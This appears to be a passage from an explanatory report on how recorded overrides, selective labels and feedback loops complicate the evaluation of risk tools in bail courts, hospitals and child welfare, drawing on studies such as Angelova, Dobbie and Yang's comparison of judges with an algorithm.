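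*A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) notes this problem in family planning programmes, where the amount of contraceptives people received may understate demand if clinics ran out. Shortages make downward adjustments look more accurate than they were. If any of the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied recorded sales instead of demand, this could explain part of the planners' success with cuts. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because many companies hold spare stock, and because the forecasts that planners cut to zero scored badly, which would not have happened if nothing had been sold.

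A forecast can also change demand by prompting someone to act. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study, describes a product with a low sales forecast. The marketing team spends months preparing a campaign, and sales eventually rise. The original forecast then looks too low, even if it accurately predicted what sales would have been without the campaign. The same problem is constant in medicine, because a warning is supposed to lead to treatment. The study recommends recording when managers change a forecast and comparing both versions with the results. To interpret that comparison in this example, the company would also have to record the campaign.

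People can also change a forecast through its inputs, as one pretrial officer in Virginia did with a risk tool. Many economic models need assumptions about, for example, government spending, and McNees points out that these reflect the forecaster's judgement even if nobody changes the output. In sales planning, suppose a planner expects a promotion to sell 30 extra units and enters this into the software, which then predicts 130 instead of 100. The planner accepts the forecast, and the company sells 110. The software's forecast and the final forecast are both stored as 130, so the planner's measured value added is zero and the software appears to have missed by 20 units. If the company has kept the original inputs, it can rerun the software without the promotion, get the forecast of 100 and see that the planner's estimate doubled the error from 10 units to 20.

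## When the action taken hides whether the advice was right

A judge's or doctor's decision often has a large effect on the outcome that an evaluator would use to check the advice, whereas a planner's forecast usually has little effect on how much customers want to buy. A defendant in jail cannot skip his court date, and a patient who gets treatment in time may never develop the condition that the software predicted. Even with a log of every recommendation, final action and outcome, and no undisclosed overrides, an evaluator could still be unable to tell how often the system was right.

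### Outcomes that nobody can observe

If a tool advises releasing a defendant and the judge detains him, the log can correctly record the override, but it can never contain what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a developer uses to train or test a model, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases in which someone took a particular action.

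Advice to detain a defendant can be checked against his conduct only if the judge overrides it and releases him. If the judge detains him, no one can observe what he would have done if released, whether the judge followed advice to detain or overrode advice to release. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail in 243 of the cases where the recommendation was visible, following it in 173 and overriding it in 70. In all 243 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond.

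In an invented log of 1,000 defendants, the tool recommends releasing 600. The judge releases 500 of them, of whom 50 miss court, and detains the other 100. If all 600 had been released, between 8% and 25% would have missed court, depending on what the 100 detained defendants would have done. The tool recommends detaining the remaining 400. The judge releases 150 of them, of whom 45 miss court, and detains 250, so the corresponding range is 11% to 74%. Because the two ranges overlap, an evaluator cannot tell from the log whether the defendants the tool recommended detaining were more likely to miss court than those it recommended releasing.

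Evaluators can get a single figure by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains what goes wrong if that assumption is false. Let X be the recorded characteristics, Y the outcome and D the decision, with D = 1 for release. A developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome for anyone with those characteristics. A model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), which applies only to people a judge was willing to release. The two differ if, for example, judges detain defendants who say in court that they plan to leave town, and the data omit those statements.

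According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an exact answer is possible only if the judge's decision is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and people in every such group have some chance of release. If the judge knows more than the algorithm, the paper offers ranges instead, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

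Other researchers try to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues that assigns a bad outcome to cases that several decision-makers would consistently reject. This is reasonable if the decision-makers agree because the danger is obvious, but if they share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reflect it. Other studies compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases.

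The problem also occurs in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for families that an agency chose to investigate. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives this example and explains that selective labels are most harmful when past decisions depended on information the model lacks.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant who pays cash bail goes free but has a financial reason to return to court. If he does return, the judge's decision to set bail may be why, so an evaluator who sees that outcome still doesn't know whether he would have appeared with no money at stake.

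### How treatment makes a good alert look wrong

Doctors treat patients to change their outcomes, which can make an alert look less precise than it is. Precision, a common measure of an alert, is the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment halves each patient's risk. If doctors ignore every alert, 40 patients deteriorate and the precision is 40%. If they follow every alert, 20 deteriorate and the precision appears to be 20%. If they follow a random half, 10 of the 50 treated patients and 20 of the 50 untreated patients deteriorate, and the precision appears to be 30%.

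The alert is equally good in all three situations. In general,

apparent precision = r(1 − fe)

where r is the average risk without treatment, f is the share of alerts that doctors follow at random, and e is the share of the risk that treatment removes. An evaluator who sees a precision of 20% and does not know f cannot tell an alert with r = 40% that everyone followed from one with r = 20% that everyone ignored.

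The usual count of false alarms has the same flaw. When doctors treat all 100 patients, 80 stay well. Sixty of them would have stayed well anyway, and the other 20 stayed well because of the treatment, but all 80 look the same in the log.

A complete override log would solve the problem if doctors chose at random whom to treat. The evaluator could then look only at the untreated patients and find the true figure of 40%. But doctors choose based on what they know about each patient, and the data may not include it. Suppose half of the 100 patients have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk, and doctors can tell them apart at the bedside but the evaluator can't tell them apart from the data. The table shows what happens when doctors treat 50 patients.

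| Patients whom doctors treat | Treated patients who deteriorate | Untreated patients who deteriorate | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30% |
| The 50 at higher risk | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 25% |
| The 50 at lower risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 35% |

In every row, the override rate is 50% and treatment halves the risk. But when doctors sensibly treat the sicker patients, treated patients do worse than untreated ones, and following the alert looks harmful. When doctors treat the healthier patients, perhaps because they consider the others beyond help, treatment appears to cut the risk by five-sixths. At Inha, staff responded more often to patients with worse warning scores, which could have hidden some of the benefit of responding.

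*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to get worse. If the treatment in the example prevented 90% of deteriorations and doctors followed every alert, the apparent precision would fall to 4%. A hospital that monitored accuracy alone might mistake this drop for a failing model and switch the alert off.

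Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and so the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. The researchers suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the advice. If most do, a drop in measured accuracy may be a sign of success. An override log helps with this measurement, though it does not give the model's true accuracy.

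### Harmful models that keep a good score

A model can also appear accurate because it does harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats patients who do not benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

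In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Researchers often measure a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. When everyone received radiotherapy, 100 patients survived and the AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 80 survive and the AUC is 0.71.

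Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that they now treat only the group above a threshold, so treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens and falls if it narrows. In the radiotherapy example, the group with the worse outlook loses a treatment that worked, so its outcomes get worse, the gap widens and the AUC rises.

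Whether a rise is good or bad news depends on how doctors use the model and what they did before:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors previously treated | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

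The last row covers a typical warning system. If treatment works, the high-risk patients become more like the low-risk ones, and the model distinguishes them less well. The table leaves out the model's accuracy on old data, which van Amsterdam and colleagues show does not guarantee that using the model will help. In their numerical experiments, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without unusually strong treatment effects.

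They found a similar problem with calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. When a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 40% risk, 40% of them have the outcome. If a model stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. A warning system that works has to lose its calibration, as the alert did when a predicted 40% became an observed 20%.

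The table is less useful for systems whose advice people often override, because the proof assumes that every patient gets the treatment the threshold assigns. Suppose doctors in the radiotherapy example quietly overrode the policy and treated a random half of the patients with fast-growing tumours. Ten of the lost patients would survive, but the AUC would be 0.65 instead of 0.71. An evaluator who didn't know about the overrides would think the model was weaker, even though the doctors had prevented half of the harm. The proof also doesn't cover hospitals where doctors already treated some patients and not others. For these reasons among others, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital adopted without a proper trial.

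### Adding treatment to the model

Lenert and colleagues propose including treatments in the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agree about the danger but argue that including treatments is not enough, because the model would learn who gets a treatment as well as what the treatment does (*Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, 2019).

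PREDICT, a real model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, illustrates their point. It estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke over five years, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes this medication. The model estimated her risk at 15%, and the estimate fell to 11% when they changed only the medication entry to "no". The lower estimate is not a reason for her to stop taking her tablets, because people who take them often have a history of high blood pressure that raises their risk and is missing from the model.

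Training a model only on untreated people does not help either, because they were healthier than the woman, so the model would again put her risk at about 11%. Training only on treated people is also common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

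Most developers ignore treatment and train their models on all patients, treated or not. The resulting risk estimates apply only if care continues as before, so acting on them can be dangerous. One such model gave patients with both pneumonia and asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. A doctor who sent these patients home because of that prediction would have withdrawn the care that probably kept their risk low. Past care also included any overrides of earlier software. If doctors had been correcting an old system's advice without recording the changes, a new model would treat the results of their corrections as the patients' natural risk.

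### Predicting the risk under each action

Sperrin and colleagues recommend predicting what would happen under each available action, as do van Geloven and colleagues. In the alert example, the doctor would see a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Both figures would stay correct when doctors began to act on them, because each applies to a stated action. An evaluator could check the first against the outcomes of untreated patients and the second against those of treated patients, after adjusting for differences between the two groups.

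That adjustment is the hard part, because it requires data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors had treated the 50 sicker patients for reasons that only they could see, the method would estimate a risk of 20% without treatment and 30% with it, as in the second row of the earlier table. Statisticians cannot use the same data to test whether an important reason is missing. If doctors wrote down why they overrode a recommendation, their reasons might supply some of the missing information. A note such as "looks much worse than an hour ago" could be more useful to an evaluator than another laboratory result.

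Some patients start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome, which Sperrin and colleagues call "treatment drop-in". QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, was developed without accounting for people who began taking statins later. A patient's low score may therefore partly reflect statins that similar patients went on to take. To correct for this, developers need to know when people started and stopped treatment.

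Randomised trials avoid the problem of hidden reasons, but van Geloven and colleagues note that these trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Before choosing a remedy, an organisation may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that it can run before training a model. The organisation assigns one of two predictions to each case at random, waits for the outcomes and checks whether they differ between the two groups. The assignment has to be random because an expert's real predictions depend on the case, so outcomes would differ between the groups even if the predictions had no effect.

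They also give a formula for the smallest number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the shares of cases with the outcome after each prediction, and 3.841 is the cutoff for the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of unflagged patients and 20% of flagged patients deteriorated, the test would need at least 41 patients in each group. If doctors overrode a random half of the alerts, 30% of flagged patients would deteriorate, and the minimum would rise to 175. Both minimums are too low for a reliable test, because a test of exactly the minimum size would miss a real effect about half the time.

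Overrides therefore make the influence of predictions harder to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call situations with too few cases to detect this influence "regions of indistinguishability". In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were not enough when the two shares were nearly equal.

The formula assumes that predictions affect everyone alike. If an alert helped half the patients and harmed the other half by the same amount, the averages would match and the test would find nothing. Hospitals would also have trouble justifying random predictions for seriously ill patients, a concern the paper raises. A positive result would show only that predictions change outcomes, not whether the predictions were accurate or whether doctors were right to override them.

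### Retraining on the results

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. In the alert example, if doctors had followed every alert, the new model would estimate a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital's alert threshold was 30%, the alerts would stop. Doctors would no longer treat these patients early, and 40 in every 100 would deteriorate. The next retraining would raise the estimate back to 40% and the alerts would return, but only after patients had come to harm.

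When a model wrongly leads doctors to withhold treatment, retraining may never correct the error. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts the chance for such patients at 0%, even though ECMO may by then have improved enough to save some of them.

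A doctor who overrode this model and gave such a patient ECMO would create evidence that could correct it, but the developer would need to know about the override. If the training data included the patient's survival but not the treatment, the patient would look like someone who had recovered without ECMO.

Lenders face both problems, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025). A bank that retrains its model on past loans has no data on the applicants it rejected. If it charges high-risk borrowers more interest, the extra cost can cause some of the defaults the model predicted.

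Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated retraining with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. The data came from two hospital groups, Mount Sinai in New York and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three situations:

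- A hospital used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- A hospital used a model for kidney injury and then built a new one for death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury had also changed who died.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

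HealthDay (2023) adds that the researchers measured the loss after retraining while holding sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) at 90%. The models therefore raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. The researchers simulated the responses to the predictions, so these figures do not measure what happened at either hospital.

In the second situation, the developer of the new model may not know that the old one influenced the data. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track when and how predictions affect care, because most of the proposed corrections depend on that information. Removing the affected patients from the training data can distort the new model's risk estimates. In the alert example, if doctors had treated the 50 patients at higher risk, removing them would leave only the 50 at lower risk, and the model would learn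 a risk of 20%.

### Learning from overrides

Developers could also train a system on the overrides themselves. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares an override to the feedback that companies use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options. The clinician is an expert, and the patient's later health gives some indication of whether the choice was good.

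The proposal distinguishes five types of override, because each calls for a different response from the developer.

| Type | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says they have not been taking their medicine, which is not in the chart | Add the missing information to the system |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | Change what the system recommends |
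| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to discuss the drug at this visit | Leave the override out of the training data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | Add the rule to the system |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers the patient to a specialist | Help the clinician and keep the recommendation |

The main example is a recommendation to prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors override it because they are unsure how to start the treatment safely. A system that counted each override as evidence against the drug would rate the advice as bad and stop giving it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". It is most likely when advice is sound but difficult to carry out, which is where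 doctors may need the most help.

The mistake is also hard to discover. Doctors have nothing to override, just as when a software upgrade disables an alert. The override rate falls, and a manager might conclude that the system has improved. Patients who go without the drug may get worse, but nothing in the log links their decline to the missing recommendation.

To prevent this, Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. The result depends on how much more weight they get. In a simplified version where each response is a weighted vote, 15 skilled doctors who accept the advice outweigh 35 less skilled doctors who override it only if each of the 35 counts less than about 43% as much as a skilled one.

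Estimating skill is also difficult. The proposed method scores clinicians partly by how well the system's current model predicts their responses, so a good doctor who overrides bad advice could at first look unskilled. If the most skilled clinicians share a mistaken habit, giving them more weight makes the system learn it faster. Clinicians also do not label their overrides by type, so the system must infer it from their past behaviour, their colleagues' responses and any reasons they give. Those reasons may not help much, because doctors often pick the quickest one on the list.

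Singh and colleagues would use patients' outcomes as an independent check on what the system has learned. They acknowledge that this brings back the problem of comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with patients whose doctors overrode it. If a patient is admitted to hospital while waiting for a cardiologist, starting the drug earlier might have prevented the admission or might have made no difference.

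The proposal is an untested framework that grew out of work on a single clinical platform, and the 35 doctors are hypothetical. When the paper appeared, validation was still under way and Singh and colleagues had reported no results. They recommend that developers occasionally show clinicians recommendations that the system has stopped making, and compare its advice with clinical guidelines. Developers can do this only if the system records the candidate recommendations it did not show.

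## Comparing judges who receive similar cases

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come to court if released. But another judge with similar cases may have released several people like him, and whether they came to court helps to estimate what he would have done. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases. Some courts come close to guaranteeing this because the judge on duty takes whoever the police have just brought in. When assignment is near-random in this way, differences in results between judges on comparable shifts come from the judges or from chance rather than from the defendants.

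In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges who received similar cases at a court in a large mid-Atlantic city to test whether the judges' overrides made bail decisions more accurate. The court ran day and night, with judges working in rotation. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Among cases from the same type of shift and period, defendants' recorded characteristics did not depend on which judge they got.

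A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the chance of missing court and on the chance of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that contained the scores, the recommendation and some details the tool did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

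### Separating skill from strictness

A judge may override a recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers intended, or because she disagrees with the tool about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

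Suppose a judge receives 100 defendants and releases 80, and 14 of those (17.5%) commit pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The tool recommended releasing 90. The method has four steps:

1. Hold the release rate fixed. The judge's 80 releases are compared with the 80 defendants who have the lowest risk scores, so her being stricter than the tool does not count for or against her.
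2. Estimate how many of those 80 would commit misconduct if all of them went free. The judge detained some of them, but other judges also received defendants with scores below the same cutoff. Say that judges who released 80% of such defendants saw misconduct in 13% of the people they released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 14%. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%. Extending the line in this way is called extrapolation, and it would be unnecessary if some judge had released everyone below the cutoff.
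3. Repeat the estimate at other cutoffs. Joining the results gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate found among the judges.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from the judge's. Here the difference is 17.5 − 15 = 2.5 percentage points, so her choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

A judge with a few hundred cases can look good or bad by luck. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this sampling error when they estimated what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm. They did not grade individual judges, because most of those estimates were too imprecise.

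Many studies that compare judges also assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. This method does not need that assumption, which would fail if judges differed in skill. Judges in this court apparently did differ in skill, since the misconduct rate of a judge at the 90th percentile was 6.6 points higher than that of a judge at the 10th, and stricter judges did not have lower rates than lenient ones.

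### Most overrides made decisions worse

The 2023 working paper found that, at the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. It estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. It also found that nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. The abstract of Angelova and colleagues' 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, repeats the 90% and 10% figures and reports that most judges' override decisions were no better than random.

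Some of these estimates are much more precise than others. The average effect has a standard error of 0.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from about 78% to 100%, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to about 22%. For the share who did worse than random, the interval runs from about 42% to 97%.

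The differences between judges persisted. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how far above the algorithm's misconduct rate the judge's would be in the later half. Each additional point in the predicted gap corresponded to an additional 0.69 points in the actual gap, a link that luck alone would not have produced.

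### What the better judges did differently

To study the differences, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. The stronger group contained every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it included more judges than the 10% who beat the algorithm.

Both groups overrode about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on the tool's inputs. An evaluator could not have distinguished the groups from their override rates alone. Experience, political affiliation, gender, race and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, although this estimate is uncertain because there were only 62 judges.

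The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The weaker judges did worse than their model, while the stronger judges did better than theirs, so whatever else the stronger judges considered was helping.

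Differences in how judges responded to the reports they read may partly explain why some did better than others. Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted risk well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, though that charge did predict risk. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

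Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after news that a defendant in an unrelated case had been charged with a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the drop in releases did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

The stronger judges also set cash bail less often, by about 10 percentage points, and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. They may therefore not have been better at prediction. If treatment or supervision prevented some misconduct, a judge who ordered it would have had good results without being any better at choosing whom to release.

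### How far to trust the extrapolation

The method fills in missing outcomes using a line drawn through other judges' results, so the findings depend on where that line ends. Angelova and colleagues varied the line and other parts of the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Judges who did worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 90% |
| Extend the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate, then allow for best and worst cases | At least 87% |
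| Weight each type of misconduct by its cost to society | 91% |
| Analyse defendants separately by race, age, education or seriousness of charge | At least 74% in every group |
| Replace the tool with a machine-learning model | 95% |
| Use no comparison between judges, only best and worst cases | 0% to 98% |

The last row shows that, without the comparison between judges, the same records are consistent both with every judge doing better than the algorithm and with almost every judge doing worse.

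A rough calculation suggests more caution about the comparison with random release. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13.2 people for every 100 defendants. The line predicts 14.7 if all 100 had gone free, which leaves only 1.5 cases among the 17 detained defendants, a rate of about 9%. The people judges detained would then have been safer to release than the people they released. Judges may have chosen badly, but the line may also end too low. A version that let the line curve put the total at 13.5, which implies a rate of about 2% among detained defendants and is hard to believe.

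If, for example, the most lenient judges were also the best at spotting risky defendants, their low misconduct rates would make the line end too low. This problem is less of a concern for the comparison with the tool, because judges released 88% of the defendants whom it recommended releasing and the line doesn't have to extend as far. The tool's estimated misconduct rate at its own threshold was 13.8%, about two percentage points below the judges' average.

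### Whether judges were trying to prevent misconduct

A judge can also score badly because she was pursuing another goal. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the omitted payoff problem. A decision to detain someone reveals the judge's prediction only if nothing else influenced the decision. Sentencing is a poor setting for such comparisons because judges also weigh punishment and deterrence.

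Bail is a better setting for this comparison because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so the weaker judges were not just concentrating on the most serious risks. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either.

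These tests cover only goals that leave a trace in the data. They could miss, for example, a judge's fear of appearing in the newspaper after releasing the wrong person. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests this fear as another explanation for the drop in releases after an unrelated violent crime, since public attention makes a lenient mistake more damaging to the judge. If so, some of the weaker judges could predict misconduct well but overrode recommendations to protect themselves. Their overrides would still have made decisions worse by the law's standard, but training them to predict better would not help.

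Studies that assume less about judges' goals reach more modest conclusions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Rambachan's analysis of a different set of bail cases, which estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a minimum and measures something slightly different from the 90%, so the two are compatible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn that 62 judges is a small sample for explaining why some did better. The result may not apply to other tools either. In Dane County, automatically following the formula would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions.

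Even if all its assumptions hold, the method cannot show how well the judges would have decided without the tool, because every judge in the study saw the tool's recommendations.

### Recommendations without new predictions

The judges in that court did respond to the tool. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain. But such a recommendation contains both a prediction of how risky the person is and advice about what to do, and either could have influenced the judges.

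Albright separated the two with a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one thing and leaves the rest unchanged. Kentucky was already scoring defendants from 0 to 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Court officers told judges by telephone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring did not change, and judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

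In about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright then looked at the border between moderate and high risk, where judges received a recommendation for defendants who scored 13 but not for those who scored 14. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail at a score of 13 than at 14. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because defendants who scored 14 were labeled "high risk" and a larger share of them had felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants who avoided money bail at a score of 14.

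The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously skipped. To estimate the effect of this requirement, Albright used the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gaps there before and after the law implied that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. If the label had caused the entire earlier 6.5-point gap at the upper border, its wider use would account for about 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving 4.6 points, or an increase of roughly 30%. Albright therefore puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for these borderline cases.

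So a recommendation can change a decision without telling the judge anything new. Albright argues that this happens because a judge who follows the legislature's advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges simply thought they should do what the legislature asked. The court records do not include the telephone conversations between judges and officers.

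Kentucky also shows that an override rate depends on where policymakers set the threshold. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, about 90% of defendants. A threshold of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. With the threshold at 14, judges who decided cases exactly as before would have overridden more than two-thirds of the new recommendations, even though the accuracy of the scores had not changed.

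### When the tool displayed the wrong score

Errors in a tool's output offer another way to separate people's judgment from the tool's advice. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving workers on its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each call, based on the family's public records. The workers decided which calls to investigate. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

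The county later discovered that a fault had fed some wrong inputs into the score calculation, often zeros for families that had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most were the same as or close to the ones workers had seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

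Workers were less consistent about scores that were too high, and mostly caught these at the top of the scale. They overrode the screen by not investigating 34% of all the calls it marked as mandatory, and 43% of the calls it marked by mistake.

Workers who never looked at the score would also have made decisions that agreed more with the correct score than with the displayed one. But De-Arteaga and colleagues show that the tool did influence workers' decisions. Workers investigated 58% of the calls that warranted the mandatory mark before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%.

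The workers had some advantages over the bail judges. They had taken the call, could look up the family's records themselves and had done the job for years without a score. A worker who saw three earlier investigations in the database could tell that a low score looked odd. The judges were mostly disagreeing with a tool that was working as designed, and they relied on details that often had little to do with risk. People may be good at noticing when a score has been miscalculated and still make worse decisions when they override a sound one.

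The evidence that the workers were right is less direct than it looks. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that workers screened out. The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate, and a few of its inputs could have changed as a case developed, such as which adult the records named as the perpetrator.

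De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they could do this study only because the county had kept the scores that workers saw. If the county had stored only the inputs and recalculated the scores later, a worker who had overridden a wrong score would have appeared to accept a correct one.

### Agreement and disagreement in New York City

New York City has a large record of recommendations and final actions, but most of the questions above cannot be answered from it. A city-funded agency interviews people before their first court appearance and sends the judge an assessment of how likely they are to return to court. *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release without bail or supervision for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation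 in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

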